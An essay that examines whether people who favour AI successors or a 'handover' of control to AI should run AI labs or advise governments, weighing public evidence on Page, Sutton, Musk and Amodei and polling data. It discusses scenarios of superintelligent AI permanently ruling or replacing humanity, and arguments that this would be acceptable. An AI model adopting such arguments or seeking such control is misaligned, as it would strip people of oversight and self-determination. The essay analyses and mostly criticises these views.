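# Should people who favour AI successors to humanity lead AI labs or advise governments?

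## What AI successionism is, and what it is not

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should replace humanity in shaping the future, or that it would be acceptable if it did, even if humans die out. The debate is usually about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and journalists and critics have linked versions of successionism to prominent people in the field, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and Elon Musk. This raises the question of whether someone who openly holds this view should run an AI laboratory or advise a government. The question is hard to answer without knowing who counts as a successionist, and people use the word loosely.

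In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026), Sigal Samuel defined successionists fairly strictly, as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir". They think AIs could become morally better than we are, and conclude that it would be wrong to restrain them or even to align them (shape them to pursue human values). Someone could accept replacement without holding all of these views. For example, they could think a future run by AIs would be fine and still want every AI that companies build this decade to be aligned as closely as possible.

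### Forecasts, handover and merging

Someone can expect AI to displace humanity without wanting it to. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expected a superintelligent AI to end up ruling everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he could see no other, and he was more afraid that everyone might die. He is not a successionist, whatever one thinks of his staying in the job.

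The future he described is a handover, in which humans survive but deliberately give AI lasting control over the direction of society. Its advocates are called handoverists. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: 'Handoverism'*. Alexander distinguishes handoverists from successionists, who want AI to rule the Earth even if that means overriding human interests. Handoverists still put human interests first, but conclude that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and thinks almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism.

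He sketches five versions, with names like "President Claude" (after Anthropic's AI model), "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo takes him to favour "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". As she points out, it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI is fully aligned, or how most of humanity would give its consent.

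Alexander's distinction works well for motives but less well for what happens afterwards, because an AI with that much discretion could later decide that humans should dwindle, and nobody could overrule it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest post for the research group Forethought, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. That design would not rule out an AI reasoning its way to successionism. Definitions of handover also vary on this point. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over our species' future. This definition doesn't mention whose interests the AI should serve, so it covers both Alexander and people who don't much care what happens to humans.

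Still, handoverism should not be lumped together with successionism, if only because so many people are handoverists. Teslo estimates, as Parekh reports, that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the labs are handoverists of some kind, and that the share is higher among those in core roles inside them. This is probably closer to an informed impression than a measurement, since Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay came out. Even people who dislike handover struggle to find a better alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) knows of only one that is less doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

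People who favour merging have a different hope. They want humans to become part machine or digital, so that what follows us is a changed form of ourselves. The investor Peter Thiel gave a well-known example in June 2025, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes when Douthat asked more bluntly. The philosopher Émile Torres recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) that Thiel went on to say he wants people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. Thiel was expressing a wish for humans to transform themselves rather than for AI to replace them.

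Alexander argued in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), though, that merging with AI will not happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, guns, cars or laptops, even where surgery could have made it possible. A real merger with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it is unclear in what sense the brain would still be yours. The combination would also soon perform worse than the machine alone. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs by themselves, but now the human adds nothing. If Alexander is right, by the time the technology for merging exists, it will be too late for merging to keep humanity in charge.

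### How far people go

Attitudes to AI replacing humanity range roughly from expecting it, to accepting it as a risk worth running, to welcoming it, to working to bring it about. A few invented people show where this order is useful and where it fails.

To be a successionist, a person must accept the replacement of humanity by AI itself, not only the risk of it. A forecaster who puts the chance of replacement at one in three and spends her weekends campaigning for a halt only expects it, so she is not a successionist. Neither is the head of a laboratory who puts the chance at one in ten and builds AI anyway because it might cure diseases. He may be reckless, but he would regard the outcome as a catastrophe. The people Teslo has overheard in San Francisco do meet the definition, because they say the disappearance of every human being would be acceptable if something better followed.

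A philosopher might argue in a journal that some AI successor could be good, meaning conscious, kind, curious, and better than we are in all these ways. She would welcome that future. She may also believe that nobody is close to building such a successor, and want AI development to slow drastically for that reason. She is a successionist by the definition, and it is hard to see what harm she does.

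An engineer might oppose safety work at his company because he thinks human extinction would be no loss. He is indifferent to whether humanity has a successor. Judged by attitude alone, he would rank below the philosopher, yet he is the one making replacement more likely. Expecting, accepting and welcoming replacement are states of mind, whereas working to bring it about is conduct, and a person can do that without being enthusiastic about it.

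People can also drift from one attitude to another. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a psychological account of how this might happen to someone who builds AI while believing it to be dangerous. This belief conflicts with the builder's desire to be on the right side of history and for the future to go well. Most builders resolve the conflict by telling themselves that the good guys had better build it first, or that the risk is not so high. Others decide that our replacement would not be a bad thing, which the essay treats as a less common but unsurprising result. This account does not show that successionism is false, since true beliefs can also be comforting. It does suggest that someone who expects replacement today might welcome it in a few years without hearing a new argument.

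### The worthy successor, and no affinity for biology

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and entrepreneur, has made the most organised effort to make the welcoming attitude respectable. He coined the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer it, not humanity, to determine the future of life. He also writes about "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro reads him as saying that morality requires us to create a superior species and then make way for it.

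An AI that wiped us out and then spent eternity on something pointless would not be a worthy successor, so someone who believes in worthy successors has grounds to oppose many actual AI projects. It would be hard to establish in advance that an AI was worthy, though, and Alexander's handover has the same problem.

Faggella has held two symposia on the idea, one of them in June 2025 at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, drawing on a report in *Wired*, describes it as a party about the "posthuman transition". Faggella boasted on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He said he organised it because the big labs know that AGI is likely to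 end humanity but do not talk about it. The description of the guests is Faggella's own and does not include their names or opinions.

He held another in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, by invitation only. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, spoke there and said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming, and said this was probably the only room in the country "where most people disagree with you", as Vox reported. That remark is the nearest thing to a head count, but it is only the organiser's guess. Attendance is poor evidence of what any particular guest believes, since Carson attended and rejected the premise.

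Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, reaches a similar position from a different starting point. It is an online movement that regards technological and capitalist progress as inevitable and wants to speed it up. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander quotes its website, via *Business Insider*: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Taken literally, this expresses indifference, and someone indifferent to biology could still object strongly to killing people. But the same site also expresses a wish to accelerate to "the technocapital singularity", so the movement combines indifference with a goal. An accelerationist who took both statements literally would look rather like the engineer who shrugs.

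### What would make a successor acceptable

The main argument for successors starts from something many people already believe about animals. A creature matters because of its mind, meaning what it can feel, enjoy, suffer and understand, rather than because of its species. A machine with a mind as rich as ours would therefore matter as much as we do, and one with a richer mind would perhaps matter more. A future full of such machines could then contain as much value as a human future, or vastly more. Someone who preferred the human future merely because it was human would be guilty of speciesism, which is giving a being's interests more weight because of its species.

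Shapiro, who once believed this and no longer does, makes the physical half of the case. He borrows from the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three kinds: organisms that evolution designs entirely; humans, who can learn and so rewrite much of their own behaviour; and machines, which could redesign themselves at every level. Unless humans have souls or magic, Shapiro writes, there is nothing physically special about us, and no scientific reason why we must always be superior to machines. That seems right, but it shows only that machines could become more *capable* than we are. To matter more than we do, they would also have to be conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Even if a future with machines in our place would be better, it would not follow that it is fine to replace the people who are here now, because comparing two futures doesn't settle what one may do to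 the living to get from one to the other.

The main reply disputes the comparison itself. On this view, value is always value *to* someone, so there is no standpoint outside all minds from which to weigh humans against AIs. We are valuable to ourselves, and that is reason enough to want to continue. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay written shortly before the birth of Zhou's daughter, Zhou (2026) writes that "there is no view from nowhere about humanity". Zhou argues that humans are right to put people first, just as parents are right to put their children first.

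A successionist will answer that people have said the same about their nation and their race. That answer has some force, but preferring your own child doesn't entitle you to hurt the neighbour's, and refusing to be replaced is very different from conquering others. Alexander asks whether a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out his people would be racist, and thinks that would be a very strange use of the word. Without taking a side, I'd argue that the two sides ultimately disagree about whether we owe it to minds that do not yet exist to create them, even to our own detriment.

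 A successionist needs the answer to be yes, and many people who care about future generations would still say no.

Alexander's own position in *Should The Future Be Human?* lies between these two. He tells a happy story and a grim one. In the happy one, AIs resemble cleverer humans with recognisable hopes. They live alongside us for a while, then go off to settle the galaxy with their own art, science and political squabbles, and remember us fondly. In the grim one, an AI with no inner life kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could call the real outcome "basically fine" or "catastrophic" depending on which story it resembled, and in which respects. He wants successors to be conscious, because a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. He would be more willing to accept them if they were distinct individuals, and he hopes they would care about art, philosophy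 and discovery for their own sake.

Even with all of that in place, he is bothered by how AIs might replace us. If conscious, individual aliens more advanced than we are came to kill us and take the Earth's resources, he thinks we should fight them, because beings who would kill us for our planet are not as superior as they believe. So he would be most willing to accept AIs that did not replace us by force. He doubts that AIs he could accept will appear by default, and he holds that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust. His openness to certain successors therefore leads him to want more safety work.

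### Torres's objection

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label is too narrow. It covers only people who want AIs built from scratch to displace us, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". According to Torres, most adherents of Silicon Valley's dominant worldview also want posthumans to supplant our biological species, but they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with enhanced bodies or minds uploaded to computers. Many of them strongly object to AI successionism, so a reader who hears only about successionists may mistake these objectors for defenders of humanity.

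Torres splits the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. People who support only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and those who support both hold the replacement view. Torres thinks coexistence is "totally implausible", because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would consume resources the posthumans could use for other things.

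This worry is reasonable, but "totally implausible" is too strong. Whether posthumans would tolerate us depends on what they cared about, and people go to some trouble to preserve creatures that are of no use to them. People can also want something without wanting everything it may lead to. Torres says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does not appear to be an AI successionist but has argued that we must merge with machines to survive. That is evidence that Altman favours merging, but not that he wants unmerged humans to die out.

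The objection still complicates any rule against "successionists", such as a government ban on their joining advisory boards. If the government defined them narrowly, as people who would let AI built from scratch replace us, the rule would exclude Faggella's sympathisers but admit a candidate who looked forward to uploaded minds replacing everyone with a body. A parent hoping for ordinary grandchildren might see little difference between those two futures. If the government defined successionists broadly enough to include anyone who hopes for posthumans, the rule would also exclude people who want longer lives or voluntary uploading and wish no harm to anyone who declines.

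If the government tried to avoid this by asking only whether a candidate would accept the end of humanity, whatever came next, it would have to decide whether an uploaded mind is still human. Philosophers of personal identity have not settled that question, and an appointments committee is unlikely to. Until it is settled, a careful candidate could get past the government's question by saying "our descendants" instead of "our successors".

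## What leading figures have said, and how strong the evidence is

A rule against successionists would also require evidence about who is one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025 that few people hold the view, but that those few hold very influential positions. If he is right, what those few people believe matters more than how common the view is, and there is better public evidence about some of them than others.

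### What it takes to hold the view openly

Someone openly holds successionism if they have said, in their own words and where others can check, that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and have not since retracted it. Predicting that AI will replace humanity doesn't count, nor does a remark at a private party that only other guests have reported. Critics' inferences from someone's other writings don't count either, unless they follow so directly that the writer could hardly deny them.

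This standard is strict because losing a post over an opinion is a serious penalty, and a looser standard would let rivals impose that penalty through gossip. It will miss successionists who are discreet about their views. Anyone trying to work out what a person privately thinks can also use weaker evidence, as historians do, provided they admit how weak it is.

### Larry Page

Nearly everything the public knows about Page's view comes from arguments he had with Elon Musk more than ten years ago. The two were close friends, and Musk often stayed at Page's house when he visited Silicon Valley. At some point they fell out over AI, and at least four accounts describe how.

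*How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which places his quarrel with Larry Page at Musk's birthday celebration in 2013. According to Isaacson, Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans, since that would just be the next stage of evolution, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. A *New York Times* article from December 2023 places the quarrel at Musk's birthday in July 2015 instead. In its account, Page predicted that people would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, with the best one winning.

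The physicist Max Tegmark gave a third account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and he says he heard the argument himself. He remembers Page arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Tegmark is the best witness of the four, but he is not neutral, because Musk gave millions of dollars to the institute Tegmark co-founded.

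The fourth account is Musk's own, which he gave under oath in Oakland in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page replied that it "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a speciesist for caring more about humans than about AI.

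All four accounts contain that insult, so Page very probably used it. They differ on whether he said he would accept human extinction, and only Musk's testimony has him saying so outright. But Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk also told the jury that Page had predicted AI would bring utopia, and that Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Someone who expects utopia may underestimate the risk of extinction without being willing to accept it. In 2023, Musk described the same disagreement to CNBC and called Page "quite cavalier" about the danger, which is a much milder charge than accepting extinction.

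The oath adds less support to Musk's story than it might seem to. He faced penalties for lying, and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine him, but he was describing a conversation from about eleven years earlier and had a stake in how the jury took it. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and the story explains why he wanted OpenAI to be a charity. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". Musk also has a personal grievance, since by his own account Page stopped speaking to him after he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the speciesist anecdote "oft-told", but Musk's repetition of it is not further evidence that it is true.

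The conflict over dates may be less serious than it looks. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that he used to talk to Page about AI safety late into the night at Page's house. Over years of arguing about it, the two could easily have had the same quarrel at two parties, and people who were at one or the other may later have merged them.

Page does not appear to have confirmed or denied any of this in public, and neither Thier nor Roytburg includes a comment from him on the quarrel. He ran Google at the time and stepped down as chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2019, though he kept a large share of the shareholder votes. If Tegmark remembers correctly, Page welcomed AI successors. But he said so to friends at a party, which does not count as holding the view openly by the standard above.

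Musk acted on it anyway. Isaacson reports that shortly after the 2013 quarrel he urged Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, not to sell to Google, telling him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." This is an early example of someone calling a person unfit to run AI because of his beliefs about it. The attempt to exclude Page failed when Google bought DeepMind for $500 million in 2014. Musk then helped to found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the court. That leaves out a good deal, including Sam Altman's part, but Musk's alarm about Page clearly helped to produce a second laboratory racing towards the same technology.

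### Richard Sutton

Sutton has stated his views publicly, so we don't need to rely on anyone's memory of them. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he received the 2024 Turing Award for it. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that we should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI but not fear it. He made the case again in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in an interview titled *Richard Sutton*.

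His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, so there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes from these that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. The second possibility is a form of merging, so his conclusion covers more than machines replacing humanity.

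The fourth step is the hardest to accept, because the cleverest people don't run the world now, and engineers might build a superintelligence that doesn't seek power. Sutton could use his first step to reply that if nobody can set rules for everyone, somebody will eventually build an AI that does seek power, and it will tend to get it. That is a decent answer, but it depends entirely on governments failing to agree, and they have sometimes agreed to restrain dangerous technologies, as they did with atmospheric nuclear tests.

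Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen. Patel accepted every step and the conclusion, then spent the rest of the conversation worrying about it. Sutton is a successionist because he also encouraged people to "think positively" about it. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he regards success at this as a triumph for science and the humanities. He also asked Patel to consider the universe's point of view. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and now life is giving rise to designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas a designed intelligence could understand itself and change itself on purpose. "I think we should be proud," he said. He thinks it is up to us whether we regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

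Patel objected that kinship is little comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a new generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens anyway, such as who controls the atom bombs. He added that humanity's record is "far from perfect" and that he is therefore open to change. When Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, Sutton accepted that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first".

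He went further with *The Wall Street Journal* the following month. Asked whether it would be all right for AIs to wipe out humanity, he said there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If we were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought it would be OK for us to be gone. His statement is conditional, but the condition concerns what is good for the universe rather than what happens to the people in it. It fits the definition of successionism about as clearly as any public remark by a scientist of his standing.

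Sutton qualifies the claim. He told Patel that the possibilities include bad outcomes, and that it is very important that any change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". People sometimes attribute another limit to Sutton, that we should give AIs good values as parents do with children, but this came mostly from Patel. Sutton first asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. He then accepted the comparison in general terms and predicted that the children would end up with values their parents find strange.

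The voluntary condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sutton's argument. If succession is inevitable because nobody can stop it, people who don't want it will get it anyway. Sutton might mean that nobody should be forced to augment themselves or leave their home, which would be a real but much smaller protection. If he means that humanity has to agree before AI takes over, he has given critics of succession a veto, and the first step of his argument is that humanity can't reach such an agreement.

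Sutton has long been a professor at the University of Alberta and an adviser to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, one of three national centres in Canada's AI strategy. In 2023 he also joined Keen Technologies, a start-up that the games programmer John Carmack founded to build AGI. His influence has come much more from his ideas and his students than from running a company. Of the four, he is the clearest successionist and has the least direct control over a frontier AI system.

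### Elon Musk

Musk controls xAI, which SpaceX acquired before the Oakland trial, but it is much less clear what he wants.

In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a post that Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* takes as its starting point. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer is switched on, loads the operating system and hands control to it. On 5 October 2026 Musk used the metaphor again without repeating that hope, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". More than five million people saw the post.

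*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to Musk's post. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Geoffrey Miller, also a psychologist, thought Musk had finally made his endgame clear. A few days later, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that Musk had claimed we are building a successor species and suggested that AI models may be owed moral concern. Ball asked two people he had been arguing with whether they thought Musk was right.

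These readers may be right, but one sentence is not enough to establish what Musk meant. He could have meant that humanity's purpose is to produce superintelligence, after which it no longer matters what becomes of us. He could also have meant that *if* we turn out to be a bootloader, getting intelligence to the stars would at least be a good result. The metaphor is ambiguous too, because a bootloader stops running the machine but normally stays on the disk, so it could describe either a handover that people survive or their replacement. IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), described the post as a recasting of his old warning and noted that he still stressed the risks of AI.

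Two weeks later he gave a longer explanation on Isaacson's podcast, in an interview that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 translated as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He said the threat to human survival remained, but that no individual could stop the race, so he would rather take part than watch. He does not think humans can keep final control over something vastly more intelligent than they are. He expects a superintelligence to treat us roughly as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without bothering to rule us. His safety plan is to make AI truthful and intensely curious, so that it finds human civilisation too interesting to lose.

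He predicts that we will lose control and hopes that we will survive it. This fits his other recent statements. He has repeated his old line about humans becoming "like pet Labradors", while backing brain implants that might let people keep up with AI (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). In court he said he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*, and described the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, as AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". In 2025 xAI also parted ways with an employee who had defended AI successors online.

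Anyone who thinks living like chimpanzees in a reserve would be a poor future for humans has good reason to object to Musk running an AI laboratory, because he is resigned to losing control and is building the AI he expects to take it. But on the scale from expecting replacement to working for it, his statements place him only at expecting a loss of control, apart from one post that may go as far as welcoming successors. He has never disowned that post, though he could easily clarify what he meant.

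### Dario Amodei and the handover dispute

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says plainly that he rejects the handover view that others attribute to him. Handover is different from successionism, and nobody in the dispute produced a statement in which he welcomes the end of humanity.

The public debate began with Anthropic's rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in November 2026 that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a *New York Times* conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither named Anthropic, but Mills made the connection in Axios on 25 November. Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal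 discussions said some employees believed that humans will, and in many cases should, hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

Mills also quoted Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball, who had written an essay for OpenAI called "The Silent Consensus", told her that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles. "People don't always think it's good," he added. "Some people do." That qualification matters a lot, because a consensus that AI *will* end up in charge reflects fear as much as hope. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety lead, had expressed such fear in September, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

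For Amodei's own opinion, Mills relied on things he had said in public:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would really want to turn decisions over to AI.
- The same month he argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy, if adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around.
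- In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he sketched a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans.

The first three concern particular jobs, and a patient who lets a machine read her scans because it makes fewer mistakes than the radiologist still keeps her right to vote. The fourth comes closer to handover, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered it as one possibility and said the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. Mills also reported that he wants people to keep control of many decisions, including some that an AI would make better. Her most striking item was an Anthropic product slide from several years ago, which emerged in litigation and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but a slogan that old is poor evidence of what the chief executive believes now.

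Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The phrase about free will came from the headline and was stronger than most of what Mills had reported, so denying only that would not have answered the narrower claim. But Amodei also said, according to the fuller account in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that handing governance to AI is a bad idea. He distinguished this from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also wanted limits on AI building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

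An Axios spokesperson told Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that the outlet stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length. Mills did include an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), an AFP report, noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

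Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer Amodei's support for handover from his writing, and even more reasonable to infer it from the much more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. He also says handover is a mainstream view in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, which he considers especially influential at Anthropic. The other leaders' statements are good evidence of their own views and might justify asking Amodei whether he agrees, but they are much weaker evidence of his views, particularly now that he has answered. The point about effective altruism is weaker still, because it would apply to anyone in those circles, including people who strongly oppose handover.

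Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, disputes the denial on different grounds. Amodei had said that AI needs "legitimate democratic processes", and Lovely replies that no public voted to build a technology that could replace its labour. Lovely also cites a February interview in which Amodei liked the idea of representative governments having input into the principles that guide Claude, but said he would not do it today because legislation is so slow. This is a serious complaint about how much power a company's chief executive should have, but it concerns which humans control AI. Someone could keep far too much control for himself without wanting to give any of it to a machine.

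Everybody involved had something to gain. Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic, and Ball works for Altman. Amodei had taken Anthropic public a week earlier, and the unnamed rivals he accused of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" sold products much like his own. So neither the accusation nor the denial is strong evidence of what Amodei privately thinks. His public position is fairly clear. He expects AI to make many more decisions than it does now, favours this for some decisions, and opposes letting AI govern.

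Statements like Sutton's may become rarer, because executives who favour successors now have good commercial and political reasons to keep quiet. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to machines, because they fear it feeds a public backlash. That same week, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

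## The argument for exclusion, premise by premise

Suppose someone does hold the view openly, as Sutton does. Critics who find that alarming rarely explain why it should cost anyone a job. The best argument that it should has four premises:

1. The person accepts an outcome that nearly everyone it would affect rejects.
2. The role gives them discretion that could bring that outcome about.
3. The belief is likely to shape how they use that discretion.
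4. Nothing milder than keeping them out of the role is enough.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that the person must not have the role. Rejecting any one of them is enough to avoid that conclusion, though there may still be good reasons to watch the person closely.

### Does nearly everyone reject it?

Most Americans want people to stay in charge of AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The true figure is probably a little lower, since some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement.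 The institute also found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how it worded the question.

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a nationally representative sample of just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) paraphrases the results as showing that 68 percent want humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent take a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 percent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

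None of these pollsters asked the successionist's question, which is whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity if something better followed. The nearest evidence is about fear. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, and the most popular ones concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. But fear depends partly on how likely people think the outcome is, and someone who is unconcerned about extinction because she thinks it will never happen may still be appalled by the idea. So the polls probably understate how many people reject replacement, and it would be very surprising if many people accepted it when asked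 directly.

By contrast, 41 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported putting AI in charge of most public policy and 49 percent opposed it, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. The pollsters asked whether, if AI continued to improve, respondents would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give it to an advanced AI system; The Washington Times (2025) printed the question in full. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) reports that the pollsters questioned 1,496 people in autumn 2025, and that 35 percent would also let an AI control the world's largest militaries in the hope of reducing casualties.

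Some of that support is probably a complaint about lawmakers. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, the free-market group that sponsored the survey, thought young voters believed the current system was failing them. The question also didn't mention whether voters could ever take the power back, and handover is so serious because they might not be able to. Even so, a split of 41 to 49 is not near-universal rejection. The first premise is plausible for replacement but false for at least some kinds of handover, so an argument based on it gives no grounds for excluding handoverists.

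All these polls are American, too, while replacement would affect everyone on Earth.

The more serious objection is that an unpopular moral view can be right. Most people once opposed letting women vote. In the Blue Rose poll, 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI, but it would be absurd to bar a researcher from a lab for suspecting that some future AI might deserve them.

A defender of the premise can reply that suffragists had to persuade people. They wanted to give a say to those who had none, and if the reform had gone badly, later voters could have changed it. A laboratory that ended humanity would permanently take away everyone's say without having to persuade anybody first. This reply seems right, but it changes the premise. The problem is now that people couldn't refuse or undo the outcome, and their dislike of it matters mainly because it shows that they would refuse.

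It also applies to people who aren't successionists. Teslo complains that AI companies are asking people to accept roughly a 10 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a future most of them don't want. Most leaders of those companies say they would hate to see humanity end. If imposing such a risk without consent makes someone unfit for these roles, it does so regardless of their views on AI successors.

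### How much do leaders decide?

The chief executive of a frontier lab can usually decide when to release a model and how much to spend on making it safe, which is plainly the relevant kind of discretion. It is less clear how much discretion senior researchers and government advisers have.

In early 2025, a venture capitalist argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that researchers have more power than outsiders assume. An AI technologist had told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number that had since grown but was still small. Companies were paying the best of them $5 million a year or more. When one laboratory's board fired the chief executive, the staff threatened to leave together and got him back. But he conceded that probably no single employee could stop a release, because the leaders control the budgets. A successionist researcher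 could influence colleagues and choose what to work on, but she couldn't launch anything alone.

Advisers have no formal power to make decisions, but they may have more influence than usual at the moment. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the beliefs of people in the AI industry, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a June 2026 interview that she had seen policymakers in Washington go from dismissing AI to scrambling for ideas about it between two trips a month apart. An official who urgently needs a policy and knows little about the subject will rely heavily on whichever advisers are available.

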